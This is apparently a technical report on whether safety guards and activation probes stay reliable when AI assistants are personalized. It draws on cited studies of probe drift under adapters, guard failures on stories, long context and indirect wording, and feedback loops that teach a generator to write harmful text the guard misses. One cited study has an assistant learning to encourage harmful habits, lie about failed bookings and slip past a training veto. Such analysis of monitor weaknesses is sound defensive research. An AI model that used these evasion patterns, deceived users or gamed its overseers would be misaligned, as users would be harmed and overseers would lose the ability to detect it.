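When every score falls by the same amount, the probe ranks texts as before, so AUC doesn't change, but most of the harmful texts now pass. Rotating the probe's direction by an angle θ multiplies the gap between the harmful and harmless groups' average scores by cos θ, which is 0.87 for 30°, as long as the two groups form round clouds and stay centred on the threshold. Independent errors in the scores damage the ranking more because they widen both groups until they overlap.

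The common fall of 1.5 would more than quadruple the leak rate by itself. With the twentyfold rise in h from the earlier example, the leak rate would be about 87 times as high.

### Simulated drift and real successors

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how fragile such classifiers are. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that a very small change can make one fail. Sahoo and colleagues ran 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, through small Qwen models. They scaled the activations at each comment's last token to a length of 1 and fed them to a linear classifier. They then simulated a model update by disturbing these vectors. At a disturbance of σ = 0.02, which they describe as a turn of about 1°, AUC fell from 85% to 50%, which is chance. Average confidence dropped only from 0.85 to 0.73, so someone watching confidence alone could have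 missed the failure.

The disturbance is much larger than 1° if they applied their formula as written. For random drift, it adds a separate random number with standard deviation σ to each of a vector's 896 coordinates. The length of the added vector is then about

σ√896 = 0.02 × 29.9 = 0.6

In so many dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to the original vector. Adding a vector of length 0.6 at right angles to one of length 1 turns it by about 31°, since tan 31° is about 0.6. A 1° turn would require a σ of about 0.0006. Sahoo and colleagues also report that AUC fell by less than 5% for σ below 0.01. At 0.01 the angle is about 17°, so by their own results the classifier tolerates quite a large turn.

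Their explanation for the collapse doesn't fit the numbers well either. They estimate that at σ = 0.02 the squared size of a typical score is 2.79 times the variance of the noise. At that ratio, normally distributed noise would push a typical score across the threshold about 5% of the time, which is far from chance-level performance. Something else probably adds to the damage. For example, the classifier divides each coordinate by its spread across comments, which magnifies noise in coordinates that normally vary little.

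Sahoo and colleagues also simulate drift by adding the same short vector to every comment's embedding. At σ = 0.02 this does rotate the embeddings by about 1°, but it moves every score by nearly the same amount, so it should barely affect AUC. They report a collapse here too, which suggests that their code may not match their formulas. They acknowledge that their simulated drift may not resemble real updates and that nobody knows how large drift is in production.

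In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used real updates. He trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models from the Qwen and Llama families, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's own chat model, and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model R1.

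In the successors, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. The probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that use similar alarming words. It changed by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark, which the probes had never trained on. For the four reasoning models, the cosine formula predicts that a transferred probe should keep 82% to 86% of the separation that a newly trained probe could achieve. The transferred probes kept 88% to 98%, perhaps because some of the rotation was in directions that didn't affect their scores.

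Both studies involve angles of around 30°, so the size of the angle cannot explain the difference. An update applies one change to the whole model, and similar requests tend to move in similar ways. The harmful requests may move, but they mostly stay together and apart from the harmless ones. Independent noise moves every text in its own direction, so two nearly identical requests can land on opposite sides of the classifier's boundary. The noise also moves texts in directions in which real texts hardly vary, and a classifier may depend on some of those directions. A newly trained probe could adjust to a rotation, but it could not remove noise that differs at random for every text.

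Real updates are the better guide to what an adapter might do, so the ranking is probably more robust than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. The threshold is less robust. Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, and it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The model was the same, so the drop came from changing the dataset. Changing the model mattered too. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's alarming but harmless prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% of them on the reasoning models.

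### Frozen probes on fine-tuned models

No published experiment appears to test a frozen probe across adapters trained on individual people's data. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) comes closest. It trained linear probes on two small open models and applied them unchanged to updated versions. Seven of the twelve updates involved LoRA: three adapters (for following instructions, refusing, and removing private information), merged copies of all three, and a refusal adapter on a compressed base model. The other five only compressed the weights.

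Compression had almost no effect. LoRA adapters lowered AUC by a median of 0.037, but 43% of the tests lost at least 0.05 and 14% ended below 0.70. Merging an adapter into the base weights made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the changed weights rather than from how the system runs them.

The results for harmfulness probes are more worrying than Duan's summary suggests. He reports that these probes lost at least 0.05 in 36% of tests (226 of 630), but a third of the 630 tests involved only compression. Compression caused 16 such losses across all four kinds of probe, so at least 210 of the 226 must come from the 420 tests with fine-tuning. The probes therefore lost at least 0.05 in at least half of the fine-tuning tests. Some of these tests used layers that a developer would probably not have chosen, and many shared the same adapter, so this rate is not the chance that any given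 user's adapter would break a well-chosen probe. But it is high enough that nobody should assume a personal adapter leaves a probe intact.

The losses in Duan's study are larger than those in Tsatsos's, even though training on 800,000 examples is a much heavier change than adding an adapter. The studies used different models, prompts and ways of reading the activations, so it is hard to say which difference matters. The amount of training is evidently a poor predictor of how much a probe will lose.

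Deliberately harmful training more often makes a probe's threshold unreliable than it stops the probe from ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train six models on 100 harmful examples, which removed almost all their refusals. Across 72 tests, probes trained on the original models still had AUCs of 0.750 to 0.995, but accuracy at the original threshold was 60% or lower in 49 tests. Accuracy was worse where the scores had shifted more. Lee and colleagues also found that models without any safety training separate harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as models with it. The distinction therefore seems to come mostly from pretraining, which may be why a short round of fine-tuning can remove refusals without removing the distinction.

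*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tracked a similar failure as it developed. During fine-tuning, a frozen probe's scores for both harmful and harmless responses fell until the average harmful response was on the harmless side of the threshold. A new probe could still have told the two groups apart. The experiment trained the model against a probe, so the scores may have moved further than they would under ordinary personalization.

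A personal adapter is therefore most likely to disrupt the probe by shifting all its scores, with some loss of ranking accuracy that varies a lot between cases. The shift could make the probe stricter or more permissive, but users would mostly report it when the probe became stricter.

### What it costs to restore isolation

The most direct remedy is to run the base model again without the user's adapter or memories and give the probe those activations. The probe then scores the same text identically for every user. This requires a second pass through the model but no second set of weights. If the probe uses the last layer, the second pass takes about as much computation per token as the generator.

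Giving a probe its own adapter-free pass removes most of the reason for using one. In Anthropic's comparison, the best probes were less accurate than a separate guard that used 9% as much compute as the generator. A probe that needs its own pass through the full model could use about ten times as much compute as that guard and still be less accurate. The pass can stop at the layer the probe reads, but that layer would have to be very early for the probe to use less compute than the guard. An adapter-free pass makes more sense on a phone, where memory is scarce, and LoRA-Guard already makes a second pass.

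The developer could instead confine the user's adapter to the later layers and place the probe below them. For the same text and prompt, the earlier layers would then produce the same activations for every user, without a second pass. Memories in the prompt would still affect those activations. The adapter would also have fewer layers in which to learn the user's preferences, and the probe would have fewer to work from. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that probes performed best when they used all layers, and worse as they used fewer.

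The remaining option is to accept that the activations change and recalibrate the probe for each adapter. The developer runs a fixed set of texts through the user's model and adjusts the threshold until the probe treats them as it did before. With 300 texts and a million users, that takes 300 million runs, which the developer has to repeat whenever the adapters change. If adapters update weekly and a typical user sends ten messages a day, calibration runs would outnumber real messages by more than four to one.

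Probes can at least be recalibrated with few or no labelled examples. Duan repaired all 111 stale probes in one set of tests by realigning the activations, without using labels, and could often predict which probes would fail. Lee and colleagues got more mixed results when they reset the threshold using only harmless prompts. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 97% on a test set that was two-thirds harmful, so in the worst case the probe did worse than one that flagged everything.

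A new threshold also cannot fix the guard's ranking if the adapter has damaged it. A determined user could train an adapter to pass calibration, much as Qi and colleagues trained a model to pass a safety audit. Even when recalibration works, the operator has a different guard to test for each adapter.

Anthropic's own systems allow a rough estimate of how much extra computation isolation takes on a server. Before adding the probe, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built a cascade from two separate classifiers. A small one checked everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one. Neither used the generator's activations, so the cascade would stay isolated from a user's adapter. It used 27.8% as much computation as Anthropic's previous system, while the version with the probe used 3.5%. The comparison is approximate because the two guarded different Claude models, but it suggests that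 isolation would take about eight times as much computation as sharing.

A developer who runs a cascade of separate classifiers can still add a probe, provided the probe can only add blocks. If the system blocks a response when either the probe or the cascade flags it, a shifted probe may cause extra false alarms or miss what it used to catch, but it cannot release anything the cascade blocks. Averaging their scores or letting the probe decide what the cascade checks would remove that protection.

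## Fixed guards facing changed outputs

If a developer meets every premise of the isolation argument, personalization can change only which texts the assistant writes. This section covers output changes that are a by-product of adapting to the user, not of training the assistant on the guard's verdicts.

### More harmful responses, and harder ones

When the assistant's outputs change, h can rise because the assistant writes more harmful responses, or m can rise because the guard judges the new responses less accurately. The earlier twentyfold example included only the rise in h. In the last row of this table, m also rises, to 30%.

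| | Harmful-output rate | Miss rate | Leaks per million responses | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before personalization | 0.1% | 10% | 100 | 0.01% |
| More harmful responses | 2% | 10% | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| More of them, and harder to recognise | 2% | 30% | 6,000 | 0.6% |

Harmful responses are 20 times as common, and the guard misses three times as large a share of them, so the leak rate is 60 times what it was.

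The miss rate can triple without a single verdict changing because it is an average over different kinds of text. Suppose the guard misses 5% of plainly worded harmful responses and 55% of indirectly worded ones. If a share w of the harmful responses is indirect, then

m = w × 55% + (1 − w) × 5%

When w rises from 10% to 50%, m rises from 10% to 30%. The guard is as accurate as before on each kind of text, but it now receives more of the kind it classifies poorly. If the developer repeated the original test with the original mix of texts, the result would still be 10%.

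The two effects also need different fixes. A training method such as SPF can limit a rise in h, which is a fault in the generator. If m rises, either the guard has to be trained on the new kind of text or the generator has to stop producing it.

The false-alarm rate is also an average, taken over kinds of harmless text, so it can rise if the assistant starts writing about subjects or in styles that the guard tends to flag. In the example, 980,000 of every million responses are harmless. If the rate rose from 2% to 6%, the guard would wrongly block 58,800 of them instead of 19,600.

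### When lost refusals make the guard's job easier

Harmful responses can become more common without becoming harder to recognise. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of each of 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks, changing only how plainly the request was worded and not its aim. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones at least once in eight attempts. Gemma refused 344 of the requests in their blunt version but answered them in a softer one, and for 297 of these, two automatic graders both judged at least one answer harmful.

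Karne then ran four guards on the same requests, setting each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chat prompts. The table shows how many of the indirect requests each guard caught.

| Guard | Caught, of requests Gemma refused | Caught, of requests Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 63% | 55% |

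Every guard did worse on the requests that Gemma answered. Karne argues that this is because Gemma and the guards all treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. In one experiment, he shifted Qwen3Guard's internal activations in the direction that leads from indirect to blunt wording, without changing the text. This raised the share of answered requests that Qwen3Guard flagged from 26% to 100%. A direction calculated from harmless prompts raised it to 96%. This is one experiment on one guard, but it suggests that Qwen3Guard's verdicts don't depend only on what a request is for.

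A standard generator therefore tends to refuse what the guard would have caught anyway. Personalization that removes refusals would change that. Gemma answered 71 of the 647 direct versions, and Qwen3Guard caught 69% of those and missed 22. If Gemma answered all 647, Qwen3Guard would flag 89% of them and miss about 71. Gemma would be answering nine times as many harmful requests, but only about three times as many would get past the guard, because the miss rate would fall from 31% to 11%. With the other three guards, three to four times as many would get past. A complete loss of refusals is an extreme case, and Karne's guards judged prompts rather than responses, but the calculation shows that m can fall while h rises.

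Fine-tuning can also make harmful responses more conspicuous. Fraser and colleagues measured the toxicity of their fine-tuned models' answers to harmful requests, excluding refusals. After training on Dolly, Mistral's answers had a higher average toxicity, a higher maximum and a wider spread, though the average was still fairly low, at around 0.3. Openly toxic language is the easiest for a guard to detect, so it would probably block some of these extra harmful responses.

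Memories may have the opposite effect. Guo and colleagues found that a model uses them to infer an innocent reason for a harmful request. If the model then writes its answer to suit that reason, for instance as camping advice, the harmful content is mildly worded, and Karne's guards did worst on mild wording.

### One guard around different generators

The earliest evidence is the test by Liu and colleagues on responses from ten models. Llama Guard 3's F1 ranged from 60.0 on responses from Llama 2 to 91.2 on responses from Starling, another open model. The subsets for each model were small, and F1 can exaggerate such differences because it depends on the share of responses that are harmful. A guard that misses 10% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 92 if half of the responses are harmful, but 63 if one in twenty is. That gap is almost as large as the one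 Liu and colleagues found, though the guard's error rates are the same in both cases. Llama 2 refused most harmful requests, so the rarity of harmful responses may explain much of its low score.

Two classifiers from HarmBench, a project that tests attacks on language models, did better on the same responses, with F1 scores of at least 70.6 and 80.0. This fits the view that training guards on several models' responses helps them generalize, although the guards compared also differed in many other ways.

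A more recent comparison avoids the problem with F1. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) had two language models, GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5, judge the same 3,534 answers to clinical questions. GPT-5.4-nano called 1,147 answers unsafe that Sonnet called safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of unsafe verdicts was 54 percentage points higher than Sonnet's on answers written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only about 5 points higher on answers by Grok 4.3. Both judges are general-purpose models rather than guards, and nobody established which was right. But two accurate judges could not disagree so often on Gemini's answers, so at least one of them must be much less accurate on those than on Grok's.

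Other results suggest that a fixed guard can reliably classify outputs from many different models. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) repeated its measurements of attack success across many models with three different judges. Llama Guard 3 agreed well with GPT-4o (kappa 0.77), and Qwen3Guard agreed even better (0.86). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Both guards' judgments also showed the same trends as GPT-4o's. This is good evidence that the guards do not generally fail on unfamiliar generators, though GPT-4o makes mistakes too, and an average over many models could hide a guard's poor performance on one of them.

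Research on fine-tuning offers indirect evidence that a fixed classifier can still detect harmful responses from a changed model, because such research often uses one to measure the damage. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* defines a model's harmfulness as the share of its responses to malicious prompts that a moderation classifier flags. Fine-tuning raised that share, so the classifier evidently still detected many of the changed model's harmful responses. The method does not measure how many it missed, so the reported damage is too low if the miss rate also rose.

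*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports a similar result for Latent Guard, which classifies requests from the generator's own activations. Training on harmful examples made the generator accept harmful instructions, but Latent Guard's scores for those instructions hardly changed. The result is more relevant to probes than to a separate guard.

None of these studies measures a guard's miss rate before and after a generator adapts to one person. Some of the changes personalization makes to text are easier to test separately.

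### Language and tone

An assistant that adapts to a user will answer in the user's language and pick up their slang. A guard trained mostly on standard English will have been trained on fewer examples of such writing. Sangfor's guard, for example, was weaker on classical Chinese until the company retrained it, though the classical Chinese was a deliberate disguise and not anyone's normal way of writing. Common slang is probably a smaller problem, because a guard built on a language model was trained on a lot of it. But a nickname that one user has taught their assistant appears in nobody's training data.

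*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety classifiers on Chinese questions and responses, and found that their errors depended heavily on the form of the response. In one case, an assistant translated an unsafe text faithfully into Chinese without adding a warning. One classifier passed the translation, while another, MD-Judge, assessed its meaning and flagged it. There were also many false alarms. PolyGuard, a multilingual guard, flagged nearly all the safe responses in several role-play formats. If a user likes their assistant to play a character, such a guard could block most of what it writes.

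Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, isolated the effect of tone. They took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a story, a news report or a bulleted list. Human annotators labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels and matched them at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting changed little besides style.

| Guard | Misses, original → story | False alarms, original → story |
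|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |

WildGuard's misses rose from 1 to 6 of the 50 harmful responses, or from 2% to 12%. The HarmBench classifier's misses rose much more, from 6 to 18, or from 12% to 36%. The news style doubled the HarmBench classifier's misses to 24% but hardly affected the other guards, and bulleted lists made little difference to any of them.

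For the first three guards, misses rose and false alarms fell, which suggests that the story style lowered their harm scores for harmful and harmless outputs alike. A lower threshold would recover part of the loss, but only for users whose assistants tell stories. Giving those users their own threshold would break isolation, and lowering it for everyone would cause more false alarms for other users. Llama Guard 3 instead became slightly stricter.

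These guards date from 2024, and some newer ones are steadier. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added text around replies without altering the replies themselves. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b changed at most 1.2% of its correct verdicts, less than its variation between identical runs. Llama Guard 4 changed 1.7% of its correct verdicts when the added text affected only the tone.

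### Long shared context

A weeks-long conversation gives the guard more text to process than a single question and answer, and even harmless extra text can affect its verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect with retrieved documents, which, like memories, a system adds to the prompt as background. Eight generators answered 6,795 harmful requests, each accompanied by five Wikipedia passages. Five guards then judged each of the 54,179 responses twice, once with the request alone and once with the passages included.

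Adding the passages changed 8.4% of the verdicts on average, and between 5% and 15% depending on the guard. In a manual check of 150 changed verdicts, 64% were new errors and 36% were corrections. If that sample is representative, about 5.4% of all verdicts became wrong and 3.0% became right, a net loss in accuracy of 2.4 percentage points.

A single passage caused most of the effect, and adding more increased it only slightly. Passages related to the request usually had a larger effect than random ones. In a separate test on requests alone, harmless passages tended to shift verdicts towards "safe", so the guards missed more harmful requests but also wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones. Telling the guards to ignore the passages made all five more consistent when judging responses, though many verdicts still changed.

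An isolated guard never receives memories, so the risk comes from background in the conversation itself. The effect also depends on the generator. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 changed fewer verdicts with responses from Gemma 7B than with those from any other generator, while the general-purpose gpt-oss-20b changed more. A developer who tested one pairing of guard and generator would therefore learn little about another.

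Earlier messages can cause false alarms too. *Safety Reconstructed* paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The unsafe prompts raised the share of responses flagged by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 points for WildGuard and 21 points for Llama Guard 3. The difference was 0.4 points for Nvidia's NemoGuard and zero for ShieldGemma. These two guards have separate instructions for judging prompts and judging responses. A guard like Qwen3Guard could block a safe answer because the user's question was alarming.

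Some users work on subjects that sound alarming. *Safety Reconstructed* tested guards on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with unsafe-looking wording, such as how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of the prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B 20% and Llama Guard 3 about 5%. Qwen3Guard ran in strict mode and would probably flag fewer in loose mode. A pest controller or a crime novelist would encounter unsafe-looking wording every day, and an assistant that adapted to their work would probably use more of it.

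The length of a text can also affect a guard's accuracy. *Safety Reconstructed* tested guards on prompts that contained one harmful cue padded with harmless filler. Several guards became much less accurate when the cue came early in a long prompt, while LLaDA-Guard, which scores the whole text under each label, stayed close to its best accuracy. If the same holds for responses, an assistant that learned to follow a short answer with a page of friendly chat would make harmful answers harder for the guard to detect.

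### Harm that depends on something said earlier

The most difficult case is a reply that is harmful only in combination with an earlier message. Suppose a user mentioned in spring that they take warfarin, a blood thinner. In autumn they ask what to take for a headache, and the assistant suggests ibuprofen. This is ordinary advice for most people, but taking the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. If the guard receives only the latest question and answer, it cannot detect the danger.

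A better guard would not help when harm depends on a fact about the user that is missing from the guard's input. Suppose 1,000 users ask the same question and get the same reply, which is harmful only to the 20 who take warfarin. The guard has to give all 1,000 the same verdict, so it either passes the reply and misses 20 harmful cases or blocks it and raises 980 false alarms. The earlier definition of the set B assumed that harm is a property of the text, which is not true here.

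Isolation makes this problem worse, because the fact about warfarin may be stored as a memory, which an isolated guard must not receive. An operator can partly solve this through the policy. If the policy requires advice on painkillers to include a warning about blood thinners, the guard can check for the warning without knowing who will see the reply. This works for risks the operator can list in advance, but it would not catch a harmless-looking sentence about where someone will be on Tuesday evening, which is dangerous only because of what the user said about that person months ago.

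A guard that gives little weight to the prompt, as NemoGuard and ShieldGemma appeared to when judging responses, will raise fewer false alarms after an alarming question, but it will be more likely to miss a reply such as "yes, that amount would be enough", whose meaning depends entirely on the question. *Safety Reconstructed* counts every change of verdict in its test as an error, which is fair if the response is safe under both prompts, but a guard could get a perfect score on that test by ignoring the prompt.

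### Accuracy on public and new prompts

Developers usually choose a guard by its scores on public benchmarks, which may overstate how well it handles unfamiliar text. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 he wrote for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. With 145 prompts, the second figure could be off by about 8 points, much less than the 57-point drop.

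Young suspects that some public prompts had been in the guards' training data, which would inflate the first figure. But more than half of the new prompts presented a harmful request as a business or research task, whereas the public sets consisted largely of known attacks and ordinary conversations. The drop therefore reflects both novelty and a harder type of request. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, but Young reports detection rates of just 3% to 50% on the new categories, so its small gap probably reflects modest accuracy on both sets.

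The test used prompts rather than responses, and a personal assistant's responses would rarely look like the attacks Young wrote. The test matters here mainly as a warning about estimating m. A developer who put Qwen3Guard's 91% into the leak-rate formula would be assuming that users' assistants write text like that in public datasets.

### Training guards on more styles

The natural response is to train the guard on text from many generators and in many styles. The guard would remain isolated as long as none of that text came from users. Karne tried this with Qwen3Guard, training on 450 of his harmful requests and testing on the other 197. The table shows the effect of each addition to the training data. Its columns give the share of indirect harmful requests caught (counting only those that Gemma answers), the false-alarm rate on indirectly worded harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate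 on harmless XSTest prompts with alarming words, and the average share of harmful prompts caught on 24 other benchmarks.

| Training data | Indirect harm caught | False alarms, indirect wording | False alarms, alarming words | Caught on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests, three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
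| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus harmless prompts from OR-Bench | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |

Rewriting the harmful requests worked extremely well, but only the harmful examples were indirect, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm and flagged harmless requests that used it. Rewriting harmless requests in the same three ways removed almost all of these false alarms and kept most of the gain.

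Adding alarming but harmless prompts from OR-Bench to the training data was meant to reduce the remaining false alarms, but it barely reduced them and cancelled the improvement on other benchmarks. OR-Bench prompts are indirect, close to harmful subjects and all labelled "safe", so the guard learned to treat that style as safe. When Karne trained the guard on these prompts together with harmful requests in their original wording, it caught only 4% of the indirect harmful requests, far fewer than before any training.

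He got better results by using harmless requests that contained alarming words, again in three wordings, and a penalty for changing the original guard's scores on harmless text. False alarms on alarming words fell to 4.8%, and the guard still caught 88% of the indirect requests. But it caught only 23% of harmful requests phrased persuasively, compared with 36% for the version in the table's fourth row and 8% for the original guard.

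Karne concludes that a style has to appear in both harmful and harmless training examples, or the guard will use it as a shortcut. This advice is useful for personalization because a developer can list many of the relevant styles in advance: stories, dialects, pet names, professional jargon, long friendly replies. It also means collecting harmful outputs from many fine-tuned generators is not enough. If every training example in a warm, chatty tone came from a generator that no longer refused harmful requests, the guard might start blocking warm, chatty assistants.

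Running several guards at once is a weaker remedy. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best single guard in Karne's study let through 153 of the 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were softened. All seven monitors combined let through 184 at the same false-alarm rate, because they missed too many of the same requests to make up for one another.

Broader training leaves some gaps. It can teach a guard a new style but cannot supply a fact missing from the guard's input, so it does not fix the warfarin case. Karne tested the guard on new requests, but their three wordings came from the same procedure used in training, so his results do not show how the guard would handle an unfamiliar style. A generator can also be trained to express harmful content in a form that an outside classifier cannot read.

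The most important styles here are those of individual users, but training the guard on their assistants' actual responses would let user data influence φ. A developer could instead adapt generators to invented users, as Guo and colleagues built memories for ten fictional people, and train the guard on what those generators write. To estimate m for real customers, the developer should test the guard on invented users left out of training entirely, because the measured miss rate would otherwise be too low. The estimate would still be only as good as the developer's guess about how real users differ.

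## Assistants trained on what the guard lets through

An isolated guard can still change the assistant it checks, even though the guard's own weights φ stay the same. The guard determines which responses a user sees, and many personalization methods train the generator on those responses and the user's reactions to them. If the developer drops blocked responses from the training data, the generator learns only from text that the guard passed. If the developer keeps them and trains on users' reactions, as OpenClaw-RL does, the blocked responses may get low ratings because the user disliked the refusal notice shown in their place, so the generator still learns from the guard's decisions.

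Meta runs a product with most of the parts of this loop. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Safety classifiers reject unsafe responses during live chats and also screen the chats that Meta samples to train the next version. All users share the model, so this is not per-user training. Nie and colleagues tracked refusals, formatting, tone and quality in the model's responses across versions, but not how much harmful text the classifiers missed.

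### Five rounds of selection

Suppose a developer repeatedly samples responses from a user's generator, removes the ones the guard blocks, and refits the generator to the rest, giving more weight to responses the user likes. If the refit is exact, then

p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) × a(x) × v(x)

where a(x) is 1 if the guard passes x and 0 if it blocks it, v(x) is the weight from the user's liking, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved the version without a guard. If users pick a favourite from a very large number of drafts, v(x) = e^(r(x)), where r(x) is the reward they attach to x.

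In the earlier case of 1,000 responses, 98% are harmless, 1.8% are harmful and caught, and 0.2% are harmful and missed. For simplicity, suppose the guard raises no false alarms. Suppose also that this user favours missed harmful responses over harmless ones two to one, so v is 2 for the former and 1 for the latter.

| Round | Harmless | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
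| 1 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 0% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 96.8% | 0% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 93.9% | 0% | 6.1% |

The first round doubles the leak rate, though it looks like an improvement because the harmful-output rate h falls from 2% to 0.4% and the guard has nothing left to block. The guard misses every remaining harmful response, so the miss rate m rises from 10% to 100%. After five rounds, the leak rate is about 31 times its original value.

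The guard's verdicts alone would not cause this growth. If the user liked the missed harmful responses as much as harmless text, their share would stay at about 0.2%, and if the user liked them half as much, it would fall below 0.01% in five rounds. The guard removes the harmful responses it catches, and the user's preference then increases the share of those it misses. Some users do have such preferences. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone, and that users preferred this.

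The effect also depends on the guard making the same mistakes every time. If it instead missed each harmful response at random, one time in ten, a harmful text that the user favours two to one would have an average weight of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 per round. After five rounds, fewer than one response in 100,000 would be harmful. Because isolation guarantees consistent verdicts, it gives the generator a stable pattern to learn.

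Training behind a filter with no gaps would be harmless. In simulated control tasks, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) found that training inside a valid safety filter produced no violations and did not reduce performance. With an error-prone filter, violations became rarer but did not stop.

### What slows the effect in practice

The calculation treats the generator as a table of probabilities that the developer can rewrite exactly. Real fine-tuning moves these probabilities only part of the way to their targets in each round, and training on one text also changes the probability of others. The kind of text the guard catches would probably become rarer without vanishing, and m would rise but stay below 100%.

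Training also leaves the user's requests unchanged. If only 3% of someone's requests could lead to a harmful answer, the share of harmful answers can't exceed 3%, so it can't reach 6.1%, however many rounds of training the developer runs.

The user's choices usually have a weaker effect than the formula assumes. If the user chooses between two drafts instead of among a very large number, a response they favour two to one wins two thirds of the time, compared with half for one they are indifferent to. The favoured kind's share then grows by about a third per round instead of doubling, so the kind the classifier misses reaches only about 0.85% after five rounds.

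A single user also supplies little data. At ten responses a day, collecting 1,000 takes more than three months. With rounds of 200 responses, there is a 67% chance that the first round contains none of the kind the classifier misses. An exact refit would then eliminate that kind permanently. If the round contained even one, that kind's share would start at 0.5% or more. Most assistants might therefore become safer while a few became much worse.

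### A veto on bad training examples

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) put a filter of this kind into a training loop in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model, on feedback from simulated users. A second language model played each user and rated the assistant's messages from 1 to 10. The researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as examples to imitate and the worst-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid, then repeated the process with new conversations.

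The study trained an assistant in four settings. In one, users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit and rated the assistant highly if they got it. In another, a booking tool kept failing, and users could not see the failures but disliked being told about them. The other two covered advice on risky decisions and political questions. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant was encouraging the habits and lying about the bookings. When only 2% of the users in the first setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else.

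Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the assistant could learn from them as good examples. They tried four versions, including one with a written list of principles and one that used the vetoed conversations as examples to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

In the harmful-habit and political settings, the conversations that the veto let through were much less harmful than the assistant's usual output. Training on these borderline examples could still teach the assistant to behave in plainly harmful ways, which the exact refit would not predict. A deployed guard that applied the same standard as the veto would catch many of the resulting harmful responses.

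The booking setting was closer to the refit. With the veto in place, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking at all instead of lying about bookings. The veto model often passed this, even though its instructions listed hiding errors as a form of deception. A deployed guard with the same weakness would pass it too.

The simulated users were designed to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often this would happen in a real product. Williams and colleagues also trained one model for all users, and they expect the effects to be worse with a separate adapter for each user.

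### Training hard against a fixed score

Once a guard's verdicts enter the training data, they become part of the score that training optimizes. With enough training against an imperfect score, true quality peaks and then falls. This is called over-optimization, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) summarizes earlier research on it in reward models.

Meta's products provide two examples with real users, both involving models that predict what people like. Version 12 of the model described by Nie and colleagues had a 70.7% win rate against its predecessor under a scorer trained on user chats, but only 43.7% under one trained on internal chats. In a live test, one measure of engagement hardly changed and the other fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

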